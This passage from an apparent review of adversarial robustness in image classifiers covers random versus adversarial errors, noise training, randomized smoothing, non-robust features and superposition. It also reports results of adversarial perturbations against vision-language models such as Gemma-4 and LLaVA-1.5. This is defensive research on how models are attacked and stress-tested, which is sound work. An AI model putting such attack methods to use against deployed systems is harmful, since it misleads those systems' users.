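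The other possible reason is that the boundary is curved, and the Fashion-MNIST figures suggest that curvature plays a part. With only 784 dimensions, noise 10 times as long as the distance to a flat boundary should cross it about five times in 2,000 draws. More than 99% of the pictures should then be misclassified at least once, but only 57.43% were. Overestimating the distance can't explain this shortfall, because the noise would then be even longer relative to the true distance and should cause more failures. For many of these pictures, the boundary probably bends away in most random directions.

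Current networks also depart from linear behaviour in both ways. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders, the parts of networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for later processing. They compared how far a perturbation moved this list with the movement predicted from the gradients at the original picture. Along random directions, the movement first exceeded the prediction and then, as the perturbation grew, fell short of it. In all seven main encoders, a 10% discrepancy typically appeared before the average pixel change reached a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. Noise of one length may therefore cause more errors than the flat-boundary formula predicts, and noise of another length may cause fewer. This evidence is indirect, since the team measured the encoder's output and not the distance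 to a boundary.

Counting how many of the 2,000 draws succeed could distinguish the two explanations for CIFAR-10. If the boundary bent towards a picture on average, nearly every draw would bring the picture closer to it by a similar amount, so many draws would succeed. If the attack had overestimated the distance, only a few would. Sutton and colleagues report only whether at least one draw succeeded.

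### One region of errors

Ford and colleagues tested whether a network's errors in noise predict the distance to its nearest error, which they searched for with a stronger method, projected gradient descent. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error lies at 2.33 times that noise level. They compared this predicted distance with the one their search found, for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for one CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training.

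For most test pictures, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the prediction. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The half-space formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The noisy copies were about 31 away from the photograph, more than 160 times as far as the error the search found.

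In a second test, Ford and colleagues started from noisy copies instead of the clean picture. They made 1,000 copies of each picture and estimated the median distance from a copy to its nearest error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the maximum that the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality allows. That counts against the old idea that errors are scattered in tiny pockets, because such pockets would lie closer to most noisy copies.

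Ford and colleagues also drew flat slices through the space of pictures. Each slice contained a clean picture, an error from random noise and an error from the adversarial search. In their main examples, both errors lay in a single connected region with a nearly straight edge. The adversarial error was in the part of the region nearest the clean picture, while random noise occasionally landed in a more distant part. If the two kinds of error have one source, as the team concluded, a method that moves the boundary farther from clean pictures should usually reduce both. The team tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown only hid the gradient from an attacker, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

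Their own results also show the limits of this account. In the panda example, a search for any wrong label found "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of 0.024, about eight times closer than the "poodle" error, so the noise had not revealed the nearest error region. In another slice, the adversarial error and the noise error had different labels.

Adversarial training can make a network more robust to small perturbations but less robust to random noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small ℓ∞ perturbations better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to convert each pixel to nearly black or nearly white, which removes small changes but not large ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's nearest errors were further from the test images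 than its error rate in noise would predict.

Projected gradient descent can also miss the nearest error, so some true distances may be shorter than the published ones. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so some longer distances are cut off.

### Training on noise

If errors from random noise and errors from adversarial perturbations come from one region, training on random noise should move that region further from the test pictures. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training pictures, drawing a new noise level between 0 and 0.4 each time, and found that the nearest errors did move further away. Sutton and colleagues, however, found that noise training hardly reduced the share of CIFAR-10 pictures with an adversarial perturbation and lowered accuracy a lot.

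The two teams measured different things, which explains most of the conflict. Ford and colleagues measured a distance, while Sutton and colleagues counted the pictures for which a perturbation of length 5 or less changed the network's answer. In Sutton and colleagues' ordinary networks, the average length needed to change the answer was between 0.35 and 1.47, so noise training could have doubled every length and left the count almost unchanged.

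The half-space formula shows why the gain from noise training is real but modest. Suppose the training brought a CIFAR-10 network down to a 1% error rate at σ = 0.4. Its nearest errors would lie about 0.93 from the original picture, while the noisy copies lie 22 away. An attacker would need to change each value by only about 0.017. Real networks make far more errors than that. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25, it classified 99.4% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 62.2% of the noisy test pictures.

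How much noise training lowers accuracy on clean pictures depends on the pictures and on how the noise is added. When Ford and colleagues trained on ImageNet with noise levels up to σ = 0.4, accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 75.9% to 74.2%. Sutton and colleagues used much smaller pictures, which give a network fewer pixels over which to average out the noise. Ford and colleagues' figures fit this explanation: their noise-trained networks scored 70.9% on ImageNet at σ = 0.2, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary network on clean pictures, but 77.5% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.15, compared with about 95%. Sutton and colleagues also added noise of nearly constant length to every training picture, at strengths equivalent to σ of about 0.06, 0.29 or 0.58. Their networks therefore never trained on clean pictures, whereas Ford and colleagues varied the noise level, so some of their training pictures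 were almost clean.

Noise training thus makes the smallest adversarial perturbation larger, but it is still small. In Ford and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training increased its size more than noise training did, but noise training helped accuracy on noisy inputs more.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that noise can help more when a system also uses it to choose its answer. In their method, randomized smoothing, the system makes many noisy copies of a picture, classifies each with an ordinary network and answers with the most common label.

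Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the theorem behind it. Let p_a be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_b the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 size up to

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

can change the winner. If there are only two labels, p_b is 1 − p_a and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_a). This is the half-space formula again, with 1 − p_a as the error rate. At σ = 0.5 and p_a = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 1.16.

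The guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape. Moving the picture by a distance t moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by t, which may lower the share of copies that the network labels "dog". For a given starting share p_a, the share falls fastest when the "dog" region is a half-space and the cloud moves straight out of it. The share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − t/σ), which stays above one half until t reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_a). A region of any other shape keeps its majority for at least that distance.

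The theorem applies only to the vote, and the underlying network's own worst-case distance remains as short as before. Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random sampling need a number of samples that grows exponentially with n, because random draws so rarely find an adversarial direction. Their objection is fair when random samples are used to look for the network's nearest error, but smoothing only has to estimate how common the winning label is, and n does not appear in the formula for R.

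The number of copies still limits the radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a guarantee was wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, this shows only that p_a exceeds 0.9993, which limits R to 3.2σ in the two-label formula. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 3.8σ. A higher noise level would also raise the limit, but the network would then have to recognise noisier pictures.

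Progress has come largely from recognising noisy pictures better. With the original method, the vote was correct and guaranteed up to a radius of 0.5 for 43% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and up to 1.0 for 22%. Newer systems first remove noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a network trained for that task, so that an ordinary classifier can recognise the picture. Hedayatnia and colleagues also trained the classifier on the denoiser's most misleading mistakes, and reached 62.8% and 46.6% at the same radii. On a sample of 100 ImageNet photographs, they reached 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0.

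These guarantees are firm, but they cover only very small changes. A perturbation of length 3.0, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, changes each color value by about two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The guarantees also take a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet picture, or more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 pictures. *RRISE* proposes training a second network to predict the votes, which avoids most of this computation for each new picture.

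### The gap in current models

Models that answer questions about pictures also show the contrast between random and adversarial perturbations. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, tested several of them, including Gemma-4, released in 2026, and the older LLaVA-1.5. They limited both kinds of perturbation to an ℓ∞ size of 4/255, so each pixel value changed by at most four steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The questions were about single objects or relations between objects, such as whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana.

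| Model and type of question | Accuracy on clean pictures | With random noise | With an adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, objects | 85.7% | 85.8% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, relations | 57.3% | 57.3% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-4, objects | 68.1% | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-4, relations | 53.3% | 53.0% | 37.7% |

Random noise changed these accuracies by less than a quarter of a percentage point, while adversarial perturbations lowered them by 8 to 21 points. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the noise had only about half the ℓ2 size allowed for adversarial perturbations, though doubling such faint noise would probably have made little difference. The worst possible adversarial loss may be larger than the measured one, because Banerjee and Saifuddin computed their perturbations to disturb the model's general encoding of the picture, not its answer to a particular question. The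 loss also varies greatly with the task. On questions about chest X-rays, adversarial perturbations within the same limit cut Gemma-4's accuracy from 76% to 17%, although that test included no comparison with noise.

Strong random noise can partly reverse the effect of an adversarial perturbation. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports experiments with versions of CLIP, a widely used family of models that match pictures with text. Weak noise did little to improve accuracy on adversarially altered pictures, but stronger noise raised it substantially, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only gradually. In a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, noise can bring a picture back across the boundary at most half the time, and only if the picture lies close to it. The altered pictures therefore probably lay near a boundary, or in a region whose boundary curves around them.

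Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the gap for extremely small perturbations. In current encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, the gradients predict that a step in the most sensitive direction moves the output about 130 to 220 times as far as a random step of the same length. With n = 150,528, the largest possible ratio is 388, which would occur only if the encoder responded to a single direction. A ratio of 130 to 220 means that one direction accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the encoder's total squared sensitivity. As steps in that direction get larger, the output soon moves less than the gradients predict. In four of the seven encoders, this typically happened by the smallest size tested, less than a hundredth of one level on the 0-to-255 scale, so the ratio can't be assumed to hold for perturbations of the size that attackers use.

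## Predictive patterns that networks use and people do not

The √n ratio does not explain why a network's worst-case distance is so short. One explanation is that photographs of, say, cats and dogs may differ in faint patterns that people ignore but that predict the label well. Training rewards a network for correct labels, so it can learn to use those patterns, and a perturbation too weak for a person to see can reverse them. Experiments on this idea mostly measure a network's accuracy before and after an adversarial perturbation of a stated size, and people only judge what a picture shows.

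### Many weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a small mathematical model of the problem. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 input values. The first value equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d values is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

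If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak value matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak values has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average and ignores the first value is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the first value, which is right 95% of the time.

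Now suppose an attacker shifts every weak value by 0.06 towards the wrong label. The average moves by the full 0.06, from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. Random changes mostly cancel in the average, even when they are much larger:

| Change to each weak value | Typical change in the average | Accuracy of the averaging classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.06, with a random sign | 0.0006 | 99.9% |
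| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 | 0.01 | 98.3% |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 | 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.06, always towards the wrong label | 0.06 | 0.1% |

The averaging classifier is linear, so the √n ratio applies to it. In this model, a typical example has an ℓ2 length of about 100 but lies only about 3 from the classifier's boundary, because the two classes differ by just 0.06 in each weak value.

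Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier in this model, including one that combines the average with the first value. If accuracy on ordinary examples is at least 1 − δ, accuracy under the coordinated shift is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples is therefore at most 19% accurate under the shift.

This happens because the shift makes a common kind of example look exactly like a rare one. In 5% of unaltered examples, the first value is wrong and the weak values indicate the correct class. A classifier that makes errors on only 1% of all unaltered examples can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must follow the weak values at least 80% of the time when they conflict with the first value. The attacker creates the same conflict in the other 95% of examples, where the first value is right. The classifier still follows the weak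 values at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most a fifth of these examples right.

A linear classifier trained in the usual way on data from this model reaches over 99% accuracy on ordinary examples and under 1% on shifted ones. Adversarial training, which uses examples perturbed to fool the classifier, gives 95% on both because the classifier learns to use only the first value. Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The usual training gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, and leaving those pixels out made the classifier more robust but less accurate.

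*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, because pictures from different classes in the standard collections are rarely close together. If so, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, even though the usual training doesn't produce one. People may be an example, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile patterns that people ignore.

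### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a general claim about image classifiers: adversarial perturbations work largely by altering real patterns that help to classify new pictures. In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels of +1 and −1, its usefulness is its correlation with the label,

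ρ = E[y · f(x)]

where E is the average over the data. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation r for each picture:

γ = E[min over r of y · f(x + r)]

A feature is robust if it stays positively correlated with the label under attack. A non-robust feature also has a clearly positive correlation with the label (ρ) on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can make that correlation negative.

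In the example with 10,000 weak values, the first value has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, and a shift of 0.06 reduces that correlation only to 0.84. The scaled average of the weak values starts higher, at 0.95, but the same shift takes it to −0.95. Standard training favours the average because it compares features only by how useful they are on ordinary data. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the permitted perturbations, which researchers choose to match what people consider a negligible change.

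Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes with Gaussian distributions, where the best classifier weights each direction by the difference between the classes divided by the variance within them. Suppose the class averages along one direction are +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and along another they are +0.03 and −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are then in the ratio of 4 to 300. For a typical example, the score is 4 × 1 + 300 × 0.03 = 13. A shift of only 0.05 along the second direction lowers the score by 15 and changes the answer, while the same shift along the first lowers it by 0.2. When the data vary very little along a direction, it can predict the class very well, but a tiny perturbation along it can also change the answer. Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial training has the same effect as assuming that the data vary more along every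 direction than they do, which reduces the weight on directions with little variation.

### Training on rebuilt pictures

To test whether the fragility comes from the data, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They began with an adversarially trained network and assumed that it relied mostly on robust features. For each training picture, say a cat, they took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps. The adjustments brought the values in the network's last internal layer, from which it computes its class scores, close to those for the cat picture. They labeled the adjusted picture "cat".

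A rebuilt picture therefore contains the features that the robust network uses to recognise a cat. Any other features come from the random starting picture, so they shouldn't help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures, without adversarial training, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures with a standard network instead of the robust one.

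| Training | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Under attack, ℓ2 size up to 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 size up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Usual training, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Usual training, pictures rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

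The usual training procedure can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the pictures are different, so neither the procedure alone nor the network's design alone can explain the lack of robustness. The control shows that rebuilding the pictures is not enough to make a network robust. The results also held when the new network had a different design from the one used to rebuild the pictures, so the pictures did not just encode one network's weights.

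The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Some of that gap came from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary pictures. Under adversarial perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.25, the new network got 62% right on rebuilt pictures it hadn't trained on, compared with 48% on ordinary ones. The experiment also can't show exactly what the rebuilding removed, because rebuilding weakened every pattern the robust network didn't use, whatever the reason.

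### Training on pictures with wrong-looking labels

Another experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of a cat, computed a small perturbation that made a standard network classify it as a dog, and labelled the altered picture "dog". The perturbation had an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5, an average change of about 0.009 per value, so a person would still see a cat, despite the new label. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network only on these pictures, and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

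They chose the new labels in two ways. In the random version, each picture got a random target class. In the fixed version, each picture got the class after its own on the list, so all cats were labeled "deer" and all dogs were labeled "frog". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of photographs in nine broad groups such as birds and insects.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
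|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks trained only on pictures whose labels would not look systematically correct to a person, yet they classified many ordinary pictures correctly, where guessing would get about 10% right. Perturbations that only exploited accidents in the first network's weights would have taught the new networks nothing useful, so the perturbations must have carried information about the target class that also holds for unaltered pictures.

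*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured a weakness in the random version. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. It is unrelated to the random labels at first, but a perturbation towards "cat" might raise it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat". Because this small shift is consistent, a network could learn the robust feature from it. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random version using only ten robust features, and it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Some of the 63.3% accuracy may therefore come from robust features.

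The fixed version doesn't have this problem, because its robust features lead to the wrong label on ordinary pictures. A network that learned from the visible animals would call an ordinary cat "deer" and score close to zero. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.8% on this version, worse than guessing. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on this version gave the correct label to 43.7% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label to only 16.2%. It had relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible animals, although both predicted the label during training. When they used a robust network to compute the perturbations, the result reversed, with 5.8% of pictures given the correct label and 65.5% the shifted one.

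### Transfer, and perturbations that teach nothing

If networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features for one network should also fool the others. This would explain transfer, the finding that perturbations computed against one network often work on another. In the model by Tsipras and colleagues, the same shift fools any classifier that relies on the weak values. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on the fixed version, whose perturbations were computed against a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations more often fooled the designs that learned more from these pictures.

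Not every adversarial perturbation transfers. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for perturbations that would fool one network and no others. Each step of the attack changed the picture to push the attacked network towards the wrong class and ten other networks towards the correct one. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network and repeated the fixed-label experiment with them. Both attacks in the table allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 2.5, five times the limit in the original experiment.

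| Attack | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a new network | Correct labels after training on the perturbed pictures | Shifted labels after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the network they targeted almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a network trained on images containing them learned to recognize only the visible objects. Some adversarial perturbations are therefore specific to one network and contain no generally useful features.

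Nakkiran also built a problem with no non-robust features. Each picture was almost completely black or almost completely white, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust early in training, before its decision boundary had bent around the mislabelled pictures.

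Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features. They argued that networks would still be fragile if every accidental flaw were fixed, because the useful non-robust features would remain. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, since networks also learn nothing from perturbations that don't transfer. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open how much of a network's short worst-case distance comes from shared features and how much from its own flaws. Nakkiran's method found both kinds of perturbation within the same size limit, so removing the shared features might not lengthen the distance much.

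A further objection concerns the definition of non-robust features. Nakkiran argued that any robust feature can be made non-robust by adding a term that is zero on all ordinary pictures but becomes large after a tiny perturbation. The new feature predicts the label just as well, so by the definition every data set has non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised the similar possibility that a useful robust feature combines with a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows such combinations but replied that their fixed-label experiment rules them out. An attack on such a combination would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the altered pictures would link the useful part to the wrong class. The experiment is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the formal definition is.

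### How useful and how alien the patterns are

Non-robust features may be useful only for assigning labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested them in methods that learn from pictures without labels. These included contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar codes to two versions of the same picture, and masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts. Non-robust features were of little use in these methods or in diffusion models, while robust features carried over well. The team concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

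This weakens the idea that the features are as much a part of the objects as ears or wheels. It is still consistent with the claim that they predict labels, which is all the definition requires. The team also found that networks trained on robust features without labels remained largely fragile under strong attack, so cleaning the data may protect a network only under some kinds of training.

People and networks may also use some of the same patterns. The frog that appeared when researchers averaged perturbations from many networks was one of 200 such cases in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. For each photograph, the researchers computed perturbations against 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph for each network, and averaged all 2,700. They showed people only the averaged perturbation and asked which of 20 classes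 the photograph belonged to. People were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

These perturbations were designed to cause any wrong answer, and they mostly contained a faint negative of the object, which lowers the contrast of the parts that identify it. When the attack was designed to produce a particular class, the average tended to contain features of that class instead. The recognisable parts also caused much of the drop in accuracy. With every pixel value changed by 0.02, the averaged perturbations lowered the mean accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Using only the part that covered the object lowered it to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, and using only the background part, to between 61% and 69%.

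The average gives little information about the parts of a perturbation that are specific to one network. Another network classified single-network perturbations no better than chance. But the shared part includes outlines that people recognise easily once they are amplified. Part of the difference between people and networks may therefore be that networks react far too strongly to a very faint version of a pattern that both use.

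### The superposition account

A rival explanation looks at how a network stores features instead of which features the data contain. Each layer of a network represents a picture as a list of m numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in that m-dimensional space. Only m directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network can store more than m features if it lets their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The amount of feature j that the next layer reads is then

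aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction with length 1, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. It usually stays small because an ordinary picture contains only a few of the features at once.

An attacker can make it large. Suppose 400 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. Changing each one by 0.05 in the direction that favours "dog" adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 to the "dog" reading, as much as a real dog might. Changes in random directions typically shift the reading by only 0.05. The arithmetic is the same as for the 10,000 weak values, but here the 400 features may have nothing to do with dogs.

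*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this explanation, based on small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers were reluctant to say how much superposition explained this vulnerability in practice.

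Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made a stronger case. They trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dropped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

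For photographs, Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's numbers as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last layer they examined, adversarial perturbations also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the account, but Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the superposition of a real network to test whether its robustness would change as well.

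Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). They began with an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them recompute the correct answer after any perturbation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial perturbation. When it had only a third as many dimensions as classes, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those the team calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

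Results on the same task suggest that perturbations can also transfer because networks arrange their features in similar ways. When the input values were independent, different training runs arranged the features differently, and 5% of perturbations transferred. When the inputs were correlated in a way that forced nearly the same arrangement every time, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps to predict its effect on the classes not directly involved, then compared the prediction with the actual effect. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional networks were unusually constrained and classified only 59% of ordinary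 pictures correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional ones. Some attacks still succeeded against the ten-dimensional networks, but overlap in the last layer explained little of their effect, so their cause must lie in earlier layers or outside superposition. The team claims that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, but does not claim that it is necessary.

### What would separate the two accounts

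*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a simple superposition account. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread among them. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of all activity, the effective number of features is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Four equally active features count as four, but if one of them dominates, the number approaches one. On simple tasks, when the network had plenty of capacity, adversarial training raised this number while making networks more robust. The number fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks.

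This contradicts the prediction that more robust networks always have less superposition. Interference could still play a role, because a count of features doesn't measure how harmfully they overlap, and Gorton and Lewis had already found networks with similar amounts of superposition but different robustness. Both teams also rely on autoencoders to identify the features, and a different measure might change the result.

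Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts. The experiment used a small network that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty strong features stood for robust ones, and 70 weak features stood for non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features in all four versions of the experiment, while ordinary training dropped none in two of them. On this view, adversarial training removes non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store. But the design made that outcome very likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacker could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, so any attack could swamp the weak features completely.

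Several of the best-known findings fit both accounts. Perturbations may transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile patterns, or because similar data lead them to arrange their features in the same way. The rebuilt pictures may produce more robust networks because they lack non-robust features, or because they leave fewer features to store. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that a new network can learn from the wrong-looking labels because the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features.

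In the mathematical models, either cause is enough by itself to make a classifier fragile. The averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues computes a single number, so it has no superposition, but it still fails under a small shift. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network with enough dimensions resisted every attack, so the fragility of the narrower networks came from compression and not from the data.

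To find out how much superposition and the patterns in the data each contribute in real networks, researchers would have to change one and hold the other fixed. One test would be to train a network on ordinary photographs with almost no overlap between features in any layer. If its worst-case distance stayed just as short, the patterns in the data would be the main cause. If the distance became much longer while accuracy stayed the same, the main cause would be superposition. The narrow layers that Stevinson and colleagues added control overlap only at the end of the network, and no one has yet shown how to control it throughout a network that recognises photographs.

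## How network structure and training shorten the worst-case distance

Patterns in the data can't be the only cause of a short worst-case distance, because networks with untrained, random weights have one too. So do networks trained on random points with random labels, where nothing they learn would hold for new inputs. Theorists have therefore also looked for causes in how networks are designed and trained. They compare the worst-case distance with the length of the input or the distance between classes. They consider a network fragile if the input length grows as √n while the worst-case distance stays about the same.

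### Many small changes in nearly linear layers

Goodfellow and colleagues give the simplest account. Each neuron sums weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does, so small input changes add up when each has the same sign as its weight. If the n weights have an average magnitude of m, changing every input value by ε in this way raises the sum by εmn. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the increase is about 0.08 for a 28 by 28 image of a digit and about 15 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

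Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these make training easier, although the network as a whole isn't linear. The most common such part is the ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If these networks are too linear to resist small adversarial perturbations, a single step along the signs of the gradient should usually cause an error.

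Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. They used a linear classifier, a maxout network (another nearly linear design) and an RBF network, which gives a confident answer only when the picture is close to one of its stored templates.

| Classifier | Error rate after one step | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
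| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network trained on random noise of ±ε per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network with adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network still made many errors, but it was no longer confident in them. It also generalises poorly, and attempts to train deeper networks of similar kinds to resist perturbations led to high error on the training data. Linearity may also explain some of the transfer of adversarial perturbations between networks. When perturbations computed against the maxout network fooled both it and the linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

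Later evidence on the linear explanation is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's linear pieces change along a line through input space. The network was less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one, and the paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. It does refute the version in which a picture and its adversarial copy lie on the same linear piece, but small changes would still add up along a path that crosses many pieces if they all tilt roughly the same way. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, cites experiments by Tabacof and Valle in which shallow classifiers were more susceptible than deep ones. The survey treats this as a complication for the linear account, but it is a bigger problem for the older idea that deep networks are fragile because they are highly non-linear.

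### Networks with random weights

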